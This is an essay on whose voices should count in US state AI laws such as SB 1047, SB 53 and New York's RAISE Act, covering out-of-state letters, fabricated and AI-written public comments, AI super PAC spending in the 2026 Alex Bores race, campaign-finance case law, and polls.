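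Proportional influence would still be startling as a rule for allocating votes. If a California law reduced everyone's risk of death by the same amount, and nothing else were at stake, Californians would deserve about 12% of Americans' influence over it, since they are about 12% of the population. If the whole world counted, their share would be about half a percent. Proportionality makes much more sense as a rule for weighing interests. A legislator can treat a one-in-a-million chance of death as equally bad for a Nevadan and a Californian without giving Nevadans a vote.

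Even then, some effects shouldn't count. Arrhenius discusses "nosy preferences", such as a person's disgust at what his neighbours read. The disgust may make him suffer, but it doesn't give him the right to decide what they read. Dean Ball complained that some supporters of SB 1047 simply disliked AI. Their distress that other people use chatbots is a weak reason for a safety law, but the risk to their lives matters as much as the risk to anyone else's.

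### Everyone a legislator speaks for

Legislators often speak for people who can't vote for them. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this surrogate representation. A Texan who wants a frontier safety law but finds no sponsor in Austin might regard Senator Wiener as her representative on that subject. A startup founder in Ohio might feel the same about a California legislator who voted against SB 1047.

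But neither of them chose the legislator, and they can't remove him if he gets their interests wrong. One member could claim to speak for humanity and another for every startup in America, and nobody in either group could hold them accountable. Mansbridge accepts that surrogate representation fails the ordinary test of accountability, which is whether a representative keeps her promises to the voters who elected her. She argues that it has its own standards, which apply to the whole system of representation and concern the quality of deliberation more than the counting of votes.

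One could ask whether each serious interest in a state bill has a legislator who describes it accurately, and whether the other members respond. That is easier to check than whether Wiener has a mandate from Texans. A member who claims to speak for startups should know which ones the bill binds and be able to name founders she has talked to, and one who claims to speak for future victims should be able to explain how the bill would help them.

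These standards don't settle how far a legislator may go against her own voters. If a law would protect millions of people elsewhere but eliminate jobs in her district, she can argue for it and let her constituents judge her at the next election. Because only her constituents can vote her out, she has a strong reason to be open about the job losses.

### Five people and SB 53

The table shows how the four answers apply to SB 53, assuming the Texas developer trains its models with far fewer than 10^26 operations and the lobbyist lives in Washington, D.C.

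| Person | Residents only | Subject to the law | Affected by the law | Spoken for by a legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California voter | Yes | Yes, as someone who lives under California law, though SB 53 gives her no duties | Yes | Yes, by legislators she can vote out |
| Texas developer of open-weight models | No | No, because her models are too small | Yes, if the law changes the models she builds on or the risk she faces | Only if one takes up her case |
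| Montreal researcher | No | No | Yes, through the risk and perhaps her access to models | Only if one takes up her case |
| National trade group's lobbyist | No | No, though some of the group's members may be | Personally, about as much as other Americans; some members much more | Only if one takes up the members' case |
| Resident of another country exposed to the risk | No | No | Yes on Goodin's view; on narrower views, if the law probably reduces the risk | Only if one takes up her case |

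Only the Californian should have a vote, and she keeps it even if she knows nothing about AI. The other four can still count in the other ways. The Texas developer deserves a hearing on how a rule would affect open-weight models, because she might notice a problem that the drafters missed. The Montreal researcher's best claim is her expertise on what a model can do, and her nationality doesn't affect how reliable she is on that. But her expertise doesn't make her an authority on how much Californians should give up to reduce a risk.

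A trade group's lobbyist has little claim to consideration herself. She speaks for the group's members, so a legislator should ask which members would have duties or costs under the bill, and whether they agree with her. The legislator should ask a safety nonprofit's lobbyist the same questions about the people she claims to protect. A resident of another country may have her life at stake, but she has no vote, probably no expertise, and little chance of a hearing. Her interests will count only if someone in Sacramento chooses to consider them.

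### Applying the same rule to both sides

Anyone who proposes a rule for whose interests count has to apply it to their allies too. A rule that excludes a bill's outside supporters must also exclude its outside opponents, unless someone can name a relevant difference between them. An easy way to check this is to write the rule without mentioning either side and then list everyone it excludes.

The rule "only Utahns should influence Utah's AI laws" would exclude both the White House, whose memo opposed HB 286, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who supported the bill. In Illinois, a similar rule would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported SB 315, and the national coalition TechNet, which criticised it. Such rules would apply equally to people who write letters, as in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, and to campaign donors.

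Someone can pass the test and still treat two outsiders differently. The best reason for doing so is that the law binds one of them. A company that must report incidents within 72 hours knows things about that deadline that a spectator doesn't, and it faces penalties for missing it. This gives it a good claim to be heard on whether the duties are workable, but it doesn't make the company's profits more important than a stranger's safety. It also doesn't help opponents in particular, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have duties under SB 315 and supported it. Investors and startups without duties can't rely on this difference, though they can point to costs.

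A harder argument rests on the common view that states have a stronger duty not to harm outsiders than to help them. If a California safety law makes a Texan pay more for a model, the state has harmed her, whereas if it passes no law, it has only declined to help her. On this view, outsiders who oppose the law have a stronger complaint than outsiders who support it.

Whose interests count depends partly on where the danger comes from. A Dane who objected to Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant was asking Sweden not to permit a danger to her from its own territory. California is home to most of the big AI developers, so a Texan who wants California to regulate them can make much the same complaint. The argument is weaker in Illinois, because the danger comes mostly from companies based elsewhere. But a Texan who pays more for a model because of a state's law has a similar complaint against either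 state.

People also say that outsiders should take their concerns to their own government. Among Americans this favours neither side, since Texans who want a safety law and Texans who oppose one have the same legislature and members of Congress. But people in other countries who are exposed to the risk can't vote in American elections, and their own governments may have no power over the developer. American legislators therefore have reason to take more care over these people's interests, since they have less reason to expect anyone else to protect them.

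Finally, one might exclude people who are paid to hold a view or who would gain from a bad law. Miller allows something like this for people with "sinister interests", meaning interests opposed to those of most of the group they want to join. The rule is fair if it covers a company that would save money without the bill, an auditor that would earn money from it, and a nonprofit that raises funds by campaigning for it. Having such an interest is a reason to refuse someone a vote or to check their claims more carefully, but if the auditor has found a real flaw in the bill, it is still a flaw whatever she stands to earn.

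## Letters, calls and signatures from outside the state

In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, some of the bill's supporters disagreed about whether people outside California should write to him. An organiser at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, had asked readers of an online forum for effective altruists to send letters, adding that Californians were especially helpful. When someone asked whether people outside the US could take part, the organiser said yes, and that their letters would show that "the entire world is watching California on this issue", and one person wrote in from New Zealand.

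Another reader advised most non-Californians against it. This reader wrote that letters from people who aren't constituents rarely persuade politicians, who often use them against a policy by telling voters they are standing up to outside pressure. The reader made exceptions for people with special expertise and for Newsom's donors. The organiser replied that there was reason to think this case was different, but didn't explain when asked what the reason was. People already talked about Newsom as a future presidential candidate, so he may have cared what voters in other states thought, but that reason wouldn't apply to a letter from New Zealand.

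Others wondered whether writing in was fair to Californians. One reader, who was neither Californian nor American, had already sent a message through the governor's website without being asked where they lived, and received an automatic reply thanking "Californians like you". The reader asked whether outsiders should disclose where they live, and whether writing in used up "some commons of mutual self-restraint". The worry is that each side gains by recruiting outsiders while the other holds back, but if both do it, offices learn to ignore such messages, including those from residents.

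Whether it is fair for people outside the state to write depends on what the office does with their messages. A message that someone reads works like testimony, which outsiders can also give, while one that someone only counts works more like a vote. A New Zealander who says where she lives lets the office read her argument without counting her message. If she lets the office assume she is Californian, she dilutes the messages from Californians on both sides.

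### What each campaign asked people to do

The supporters' campaign page, *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, gave callers a script that began with their name and town. It told people using the governor's web form to select "Pro" as their stance and mention where they lived, and it asked letter writers to name their town. Outsiders could still take part, but the governor's office could tell them from residents if they followed the instructions honestly.

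Andreessen Horowitz was more careful about residence. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the firm set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. A constituent who sends a form letter is willing to put her name to it, but she may not have read the bill and might not have objected to it without being asked. The letter's arguments are the firm's. The bill's supporters offered no letter template on their page because they wanted each letter to be unique, though they did supply example text for calls and web messages.

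Supporters also had a letter from experts, which didn't depend on where the signers lived. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, urged Newsom and the legislature's leaders to support the bill. Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Lawrence Lessig at Harvard. Only Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, had a post in California. All four gave their affiliations, so readers could see that most of them worked outside the state.

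Their expertise covers some of their claims better than others. Three of them are AI researchers, so their view that catastrophic risks could emerge within years rather than decades deserves attention. Lessig, a law professor, is well placed to judge whether the bill made developers strictly liable. But their claim that it is absurd to expect large companies to leave the world's fifth-largest economy is a business forecast. Calling the bill the "bare minimum" is partly a value judgment, which their expertise doesn't settle.

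### How offices sort and count messages

A message to an official can get a reply, be counted in a tally or be added to a committee's list. One person on the forum, who had worked for someone in government almost 20 years earlier, recalled that staff recorded each writer's name and added it to the count for or against without reading the note. Another, who had worked in political offices, advised Californians to use their representative's contact form, because the address they entered would prove that they were constituents. The same person thought that a flood of messages on one issue was significant, since most people never call. These are two anonymous recollections, so they don't show how common such practices are.

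Committee lists of supporters and opponents are easier to check, because Assembly committee staff publish them in their analysis of each bill the committee considers. Transformer notes that the Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having "concerns". Reporting that "three tech giants opposed the bill" would obscure these differences. A trade association also gets one entry however many members it has, and Transformer adds that a company may not share every position its trade group takes.

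The best evidence on how legislators treat people from outside their districts comes from a field experiment in Broockman's *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks' Interests* (2013). In November 2010, Broockman emailed all 6,928 U.S. state legislators, posing as a man who wanted help signing up for unemployment benefits. He used the name Tyrone Washington, which most readers would take to be a Black man's. He randomly varied whether Washington claimed to live in the legislator's district or in a well-known city elsewhere in the same state. He then removed legislators whose emails bounced, whose staff worked for several members, or who might have heard about the emails from colleagues, which left 5,593.

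| Where the sender claimed to live | Share of legislators who replied |
|---|---|
| In the legislator's district | 55.5% |
| Far outside it, in the same state | 28.9% |

Legislators were about half as likely to reply to the man when he lived elsewhere. The reply rate fell by 14.7 percentage points among Black legislators and by 27.5 among other legislators. Broockman concluded that Black legislators were more willing to help a Black person who could do nothing for them politically, which is the surrogate representation that Mansbridge describes. A legislator who already worries about AI might also be more open to an outsider who shares the worry, but the experiment didn't test that.

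These results support part of what the sceptical reader on the forum wrote, since legislators clearly notice where a person lives. But they don't ignore everyone else, as more than a quarter replied to the outsider. The experiment is less informative about a foreigner who writes to a governor about a bill. Its outsider lived in the same state, so in California he would have been Newsom's constituent. He also wanted personal help rather than a change in policy, and a reply doesn't show how a legislator would vote. Broockman didn't test whether outside letters damage a cause, so that part of the warning is plausible but unproven.

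### Reading a list of signatures

After the veto, the bill's sponsors said that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition. Opponents cited letters from startups, researchers and investors. To judge a claim such as "over 4,000 callers" or "140 startups", a reader needs to know where the participants live, whether any were counted twice, who organised them, what they know, and how many others could have joined but didn't.

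The opponents' *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047 is a good one to practise on, because its organisers published every name. It has 228 numbered entries. (The page gives the date of its last update as September 2023, a year before the bill reached Newsom, so 2023 is presumably a typo for 2024.)

The list gives each person's name, title and organisation, but not where they live. University posts are only a rough guide, since they show where people work. Ten signatories list a university in California, nine list one elsewhere in the United States, one lists Oxford and one lists Queen's University in Canada. The president of a French Linux club also signed. Most of the others work for companies whose location the list doesn't give. A few people mention California in their messages, including one who was born and raised there, but readers can't tell from this page how many signatories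 are Californians.

One signatory objected that voices from outside the state and the country were "nothing more than our competition". He was complaining about the bill's supporters, but the same objection would apply to at least a dozen people who signed the letter with him, assuming they live near where they work.

Four people appear twice, and removing the duplicates leaves 224 names. Three of the four work for the same company, Kindo. Two consecutive entries, one under what looks like a pseudonym and one under a first name only, include almost the same sentence about California leading an "open wave in AI". One person may have copied the other, or signed twice. Two people who left messages are missing from the numbered names. Twelve messages consist only of "This is a message from" and the person's name, probably because the form filled in an empty box. None of this suggests fraud, and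 it barely changes the total.

The right total also depends on whether the claim is about people or startups. Six of the 224 people work for Kindo and seven for Black Forest Labs, another AI company, so these 13 opponents count as only two startups.

Neither the veto letter nor its list of signatories names an organiser. The letter warns of a chilling effect on "the small business entrepreneurship that makes California a leader", which is nearly identical to a phrase in Andreessen Horowitz's own open letter. Three signatories work for the firm or its cryptocurrency arm. Whoever wrote the veto letter had probably read the firm's letter or worked from the same draft, but that doesn't prove that the firm organised the signatures. At least 14 signatories work for think tanks, trade groups and other policy organisations, most of them national. Their job is to follow legislation, so their signatures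 are weak evidence of how worried ordinary founders were.

Many of the messages express only a preference, such as "Don't kill what makes California great!", and should count only in a tally of residents, if at all. Others contain an argument that a legislator can assess without knowing where the writer lives. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that a duty of reasonable care would lead companies to copy one another's precautions, because doing something new would be legally riskier, and that safety practices would then stop improving. This is a real objection to the bill, regardless of how many other people oppose it.

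A third kind of message contains a checkable factual claim. The founder of Nous Research wrote that his company had started moving its offices out of California in response to SB 1047. This claim is more specific than Andreessen Horowitz's examples of departing companies, and a reporter could confirm it from leases or company filings.

Anyone could sign through a form on the page, so the 224 signatories are an unknown share of the people who saw it. The supporters' numbers have the same problem. The sponsors counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies on their side, but this figure means little without knowing how many people those companies employ and how many of them the organisers asked. For the "140 startups", it would help to know how many startups received the letter and declined to sign.

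The total of 4,000 callers doesn't separate Californians from others, and it may count some people more than once. Even if every caller was a different Californian, they were about one in 10,000 of the state's 39 million residents. The calls do show that the bill had committed supporters, since a call takes more effort than a click. But people who call are unusual, so neither their number nor the length of the opponents' list can show what most Californians thought. That would take a survey whose participants didn't select themselves.

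### Fabricated and machine-written messages

All these tests assume that the people named on a message agreed to send it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

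Fake comments came from both sides. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), a coalition of broadband companies and trade groups spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments. The firms it hired were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up comments and attached real people's names without asking them. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) quotes the attorney general's report on a comment favouring repeal that was submitted in the name of a man from Nassau, New York, seven years after his death. The Daily Beast reports that a 19-year-old college student in California used software and invented identities to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal.

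Three of the hired firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Law&Crime reports that the attorney general didn't find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, though she called their conduct a serious concern. An organiser can therefore be responsible for many fake comments without having written or ordered any, which is another reason to ask who collected the names and how.

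A more recent case shows how hard it is to prove fabrication. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, was about to vote on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the fees arrived through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders and got five answers. Two people confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three might have forgotten. After the story appeared, he also denied that AI had written the letters.

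A sample of five, three of whom denied writing, is far too small to estimate how many of the 20,000 were fake. Even if the five were chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen senders denied writing, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. The result would still be misleading if people who had never written were more likely to reply than people who had.

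It is also unclear how much the emails mattered. The board rejected the fees 7–5, and insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions other pressures. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people took part in the meeting, many worried about cost. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to the consultant who ran the campaign. Exposing the fabricated messages doesn't show that the public supported the rules, because there can be real opposition as well.

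Fabricated messages can also pass a residence check if they carry the names of real residents. Streetsblog describes New Yorkers who denied sending emails about car insurance that their state legislator had received under their names. One of them had recently filled out a request for insurance quotes. In February 2026, Washington State lawmakers received tens of thousands of comments against a tax on millionaires through the legislature's official website. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the supposed opponents included dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax.

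Machine-written messages differ in that the sender may hold the view they express. Antell opposed a media merger and wrote a 14-word letter asking California's attorney general to block it. The campaign's software replaced her letter with a longer, smoother one under her name. The organiser on the forum suggested a similar approach without software, in which people draft letters for friends and relatives and then ask if they would send them. If a friend agrees, the letter is evidence of her support, but not of how much thought she has given the bill.

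| Type of message | Did the named person agree to it? | Who chose the words? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal letter | Yes | The sender | Her view, her reasons and some effort |
| Form letter | Yes | The organiser | Her view, with little effort |
| Machine-written letter | Yes, at least to the position | Software | The same as a form letter, though it looks personal |
| Fabricated letter | No | Whoever made it up | Nothing about the person named |

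Staff used to spot organised campaigns by their identical wording. Software can now write each letter differently, so varied wording is no longer good evidence that people wrote independently.

California's legislature responded in August 2026 by passing SB 1159. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), the bill prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, and clarifies that agencies don't have to treat messages from bots as if they came from people. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, asked how a small office could find "three or four real human beings" among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours.

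The ban might not cover someone who invents comments without AI, as the firms in the net neutrality case could have done with a list of names and a template. The bill also doesn't help an office tell residents from outsiders, since the ban wouldn't cover a New Zealander who writes her own letter. An office that wants to rely on a large number of messages can still do what the air district tried, by asking a random sample of senders whether they sent the message and where they live.

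## Campaign money from outside the district

Donations are easier to trace than letters, because federal candidates must report the name and address of everyone who gives them more than $200. Reporters used those records in 2026, when Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress. He entered the Democratic primary in the 12th district, which covers midtown and much of upper Manhattan.

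By the start of the year, Bores had raised $2.2 million. Only 12% of it came from district residents, according to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026). Manhattan as a whole supplied 16%, New York City 22% and New York State about a quarter. Almost half came from California, including 17% from Berkeley.

People comparing Bores with his main rival, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, may be tempted to set 12% against 68%. But Lasher's 68% is his share from Manhattan, so the matching figure for Bores is 16%. The gap is still large. Multiplying each share by the candidate's total gives the dollars behind it:

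| Candidate | Total raised | Share from Manhattan | Money from Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | $1.4 million | 68% | About $950,000 |
| Jack Schlossberg | $1.1 million | 41% | About $450,000 |
| Alex Bores | $2.2 million | 16% | About $350,000 |

Bores's local fundraising looks stronger in dollars than as a percentage. His 12% from the district comes to about $264,000, which City & State called in line with his top competitors. His campaign claimed the second-highest total from donors in Manhattan and the district. He was third in the Manhattan figures, but the claim could be true of the district alone.

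The district share measures how much a candidate depends on outsiders, but it is a poor measure of local support. If Bores had refused every donation from California, his total would have fallen to about $1.1 million and his district share would have doubled to 24%, with no additional donations from the district.

Neither number shows how many people gave. The federal limit was $3,500 per election, so $264,000 could have come from about 75 people giving the maximum for the primary or from 2,640 people giving $100 each. The district is also one of the richest in the country, and money raised there mostly reflects the views of its wealthier residents.

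Bores's Californian donors had more reason to care about this race than about one for the New York legislature, because laws passed by Congress also apply in California. City & State linked their support to his career in technology and to effective altruist networks. They may have seen him as a surrogate representative on AI, but the seat represents people in Manhattan, who could reasonably ask why so much of his campaign money came from elsewhere.

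### Testing the super PACs the same way

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal rules for AI, named Bores its main target in November 2025. Bores recalled in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that the group soon pledged at least $10 million to defeat him.

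Leading the Future had received about $125.79 million by 29 October 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). Five donors gave $125 million of that:

- Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million.
- Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each.
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $12.5 million each.

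If none of the five lives in the 12th district, at most 0.6% of the money came from there. By that measure, the group attacking Bores was much less local than his campaign.

The main group supporting him is Public First Action, a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs, which favours stricter AI rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported after the primary that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so that half also came from outside the district. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026) described the other funders as "less clear". A nonprofit of this kind generally doesn't have to name its donors, so nobody can work out from public records how much of its money was local.

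Anthropic made it a condition that its money not be spent on elections, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarised an investigation by The Intercept. Even with this condition, a gift that pays for a group's other work leaves the group more of its other money to spend on campaigns.

Each side presented the other's money as outside interference. Newsday (2026) reported that Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were trying to "send Alex Bores to Congress". In his essay a week before the vote, Bores attacked Leading the Future's spending but did not mention the larger sums that AI groups had spent to help him. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Newsday that the group had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic gave anything. He described the contest as one between "two philosophical movements" with wealthy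 supporters.

Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages against Bores when Public First Action's Democratic arm put $450,000 into the race in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). This timing seems to contradict Leading the Future's further argument that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war.

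Lasher also had a large backer in Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, who put $10 million behind him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bloomberg has long lived on the Upper East Side, inside the district, and this is the main reason a geographic test makes Lasher look like the local candidate. Of Bloomberg's $10 million and the $1.4 million Lasher had raised by the start of the year, about 96% came from Manhattan, but the share falls to about 8% if Bloomberg is not counted as local.

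### Why the totals for one race differ

News stories give very different figures for AI spending on the Bores race, but most of the figures are compatible because they count different things. One of these stories, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), appeared after the general election.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million | Spending against Bores, shortly before the vote | Newsday |
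| $8.2 million | Spending against Bores in the whole primary | HR NEWS |
| $10 million | Leading the Future's pledge against Bores | Bores |
| $13.2 million | Spending for Bores by the Public First network | HR NEWS |
| $15 million | The same, in a later report | NDTV Profit |
| $19 million | Spending for Bores by all super PACs favouring AI safety rules | Rogelberg |
| $21 million | Spending for Bores by five super PACs, as Leading the Future counted it | The New Republic |
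| $21.3 million | Spending by both main networks, for and against Bores | HR NEWS |
| $27 million | All AI super PAC spending, for and against Bores | Rogelberg |

Of the two figures near $21 million, one is Leading the Future's claim about how much money helped Bores, and the other is both networks' combined spending. It is less clear why the $13.2 million and $15 million figures differ, but the larger one may include costs that the network didn't report as spending on the candidate.

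By all these counts, AI groups spent more to elect Bores than to defeat him. Saying that AI money "buried" him leaves this out, and calling him Anthropic's candidate leaves out that Leading the Future attacked him first.

### Bores's defeat

Lasher won the primary on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 39.1%, Bores had 35% and Schlossberg had 11%, according to HR NEWS. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

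Bores may have lost for reasons other than the $8 million in attacks against him. Lasher was already the favourite, and he had endorsements from Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, as well as Bloomberg's money. Some voters may have disliked Bores's past work for Palantir, a data company whose software the government has used in immigration enforcement.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which supports laws like RAISE, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he credited the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. But Bores was also becoming better known, as outside groups spent well over $10 million to introduce him. That money could also have hurt him, since his opponents used it to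 call him a pawn in a fight between two companies.

The effect of the money is unknown because no one knows how Bores would have done without it. He lost by four points, a margin small enough that almost any of these influences could have decided the race, and their effects can't be separated from a single election.

The result also didn't show whether voters supported RAISE, because Lasher had co-sponsored the bill and voters who liked it could choose either man. Before the vote, Carson said, "We win either way."

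### The rest of the 2026 elections

Public First put its total spending on the 2026 elections at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Together that is at least $117 million. The Intercept counted about half as much, according to HR NEWS, with $50.7 million in the primaries and another $8.5 million in the general election by 26 October.

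The analysis stopped more than a week before election day and covered only direct spending on candidates, not advertisements about issues. Truthdig reported that a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future spent more than $5 million on such advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas without endorsing anyone.

Leading the Future said that it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its filings for that year showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure probably included pledges, which donors can withdraw. Greg Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the group's part in the Bores race. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future passed $20 million to two affiliates in the spring, so adding up all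 three groups' receipts would count that money twice.

Both networks spent much less on candidates after the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October, although Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in the bank. The Intercept attributed the drop to public hostility towards AI and data centres. That may be part of the reason, but the primary in effect decides who wins a safe district, so a group with no loyalty to either party has reason to spend early anyway.

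The retreat was partial. In the last weeks, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

Success rates are a poor measure of either network's influence. Leading the Future had 41 winners among its 48 congressional candidates, with two races still uncalled, while 10 of Public First's 17 won. But Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won without help. The candidates it supported also didn't always agree with its donors. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming Republican governor, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the donors opposed.

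Other sponsors of AI bills did better than Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco House seat in November, although Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan. Chan conceded the next day (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). Wiener led 55% to 44% with about 57% of the vote counted (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI law, also won a House seat. Public First supported both men.

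Wiener's race is a useful check on rules about outside money because Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, is a local donor in his district and an outsider in Bores's. Someone who objects to Anthropic's money only in New York is objecting to the company's location, but someone who objects in both places must have another reason, such as the size of the gift or the company's stake in the law.

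Broadband Breakfast reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286, won his June primary and then became senator-elect. He had campaigned against AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors.

These three wins don't show that voters rewarded the bills, because Wiener was also known for his work on housing and civil rights, and Fiefia for a law on social media data. Going by the published totals, none of the three faced an attack from AI groups as large as the one on Bores.

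### Whether outside donors change votes in Congress

Election results can't show whether donors influence politicians once they are in office. Canes-Wrone and Miller looked for this influence in *Out-of-District Donors and Representation in the US House* (2022) by comparing House members' votes with survey answers on the same issues from constituents and from donors around the country. Members who relied more on money from outside their districts tended to vote more in line with the national donors.

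This is a correlation, and donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. Bores had written RAISE before the Californian donations to his congressional campaign arrived, so those donations can't explain his support for it. The evidence of donor influence would be stronger if he had won and then changed his position on a question where his donors and his district disagreed.

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the group told only some offices, chosen at random, that they were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others.

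The effect is large, but it concerns meetings, not votes. The donors also lived in the districts of the congressmen they contacted, so a donor in Berkeley might have more trouble getting a meeting with a congressman from Manhattan. The finding is a reason to ask legislators which donors and which constituents without money they met before deciding on an AI bill.

### Can the law keep outside donors out?

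Americans may give to congressional candidates anywhere in the country, under the same limits as local residents. Some states have tried to restrict outside money in their own elections, mostly without success.

Oregon voters approved a measure in 1994 that penalised candidates for state office who took more than 10% of their funds from outside their district. A similar rule for Congress would have penalised Bores, Lasher and Schlossberg. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the measure down in *VanNatta v. Keisling* (1998). Governments can limit donations to prevent corruption, but Oregon's rule covered outside gifts of every size, and the state couldn't show that all of these gifts had a corrupting effect.

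Alaska instead capped the total a state House candidate could take from out-of-state residents at $3,000 a year. The Ninth Circuit rejected this cap too, in *Thompson v. Hebdon* (2018), because it was aimed at outsiders' general influence and not at the exchange of money for official favours.

The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2019, but the justices were concerned with Alaska's separate $500 limit on individual donations, which the Ninth Circuit had upheld, rather than with the cap on nonresidents' donations. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit struck down the $500 limit and stood by its ruling against the nonresident cap. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a state may cap nonresidents' donations.

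However, federal law bars foreign nationals, except lawful permanent residents, from giving or spending money to influence federal, state or local elections. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban against a challenge by two foreign citizens living temporarily in New York. It reasoned that the country may exclude foreigners from activities that are part of governing itself. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year.

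Oregon could have made much the same argument about people from other districts, but the courts didn't accept self-government as a reason to exclude fellow Americans. Distinguishing between foreign donors and Americans from outside the district makes most sense for Congress, whose laws bind donors in every state. It is less convincing for a state legislature, because a donor from Texas may be no more bound by Oregon's laws than a donor from Canada.

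The ban on foreign money doesn't stop foreigners from arguing about policy. A Canadian researcher in Montreal can write to a member of Congress about model testing but can't donate to the member's campaign. Voters have little way to check whether a group obeys the ban when its money comes through a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors. There is no sign that either AI network took foreign money, but public filings alone can't rule it out.

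## What polls show about public support

Both sides of the 2024 dispute over SB 1047 cited polls as evidence of what Californians wanted, because polls also reach people who don't write letters, call or donate. Support was 77% in a poll for one of the bill's sponsors and 28% in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill.

Press releases rarely explain such a gap. The explanation is usually in the questionnaire or the "toplines", a document that lists each question with the percentage who gave each answer. A reader needs to know who paid for the poll, whom the pollster meant to represent, how many people took part, and how the pollster found them. The exact question, whatever respondents read before it, and the share who had no opinion also matter.

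### The 2024 polls on SB 1047

The 77% figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm interviewed 800 likely voters in May, by phone and online, using the state's voter file. According to the magazine The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the poll.

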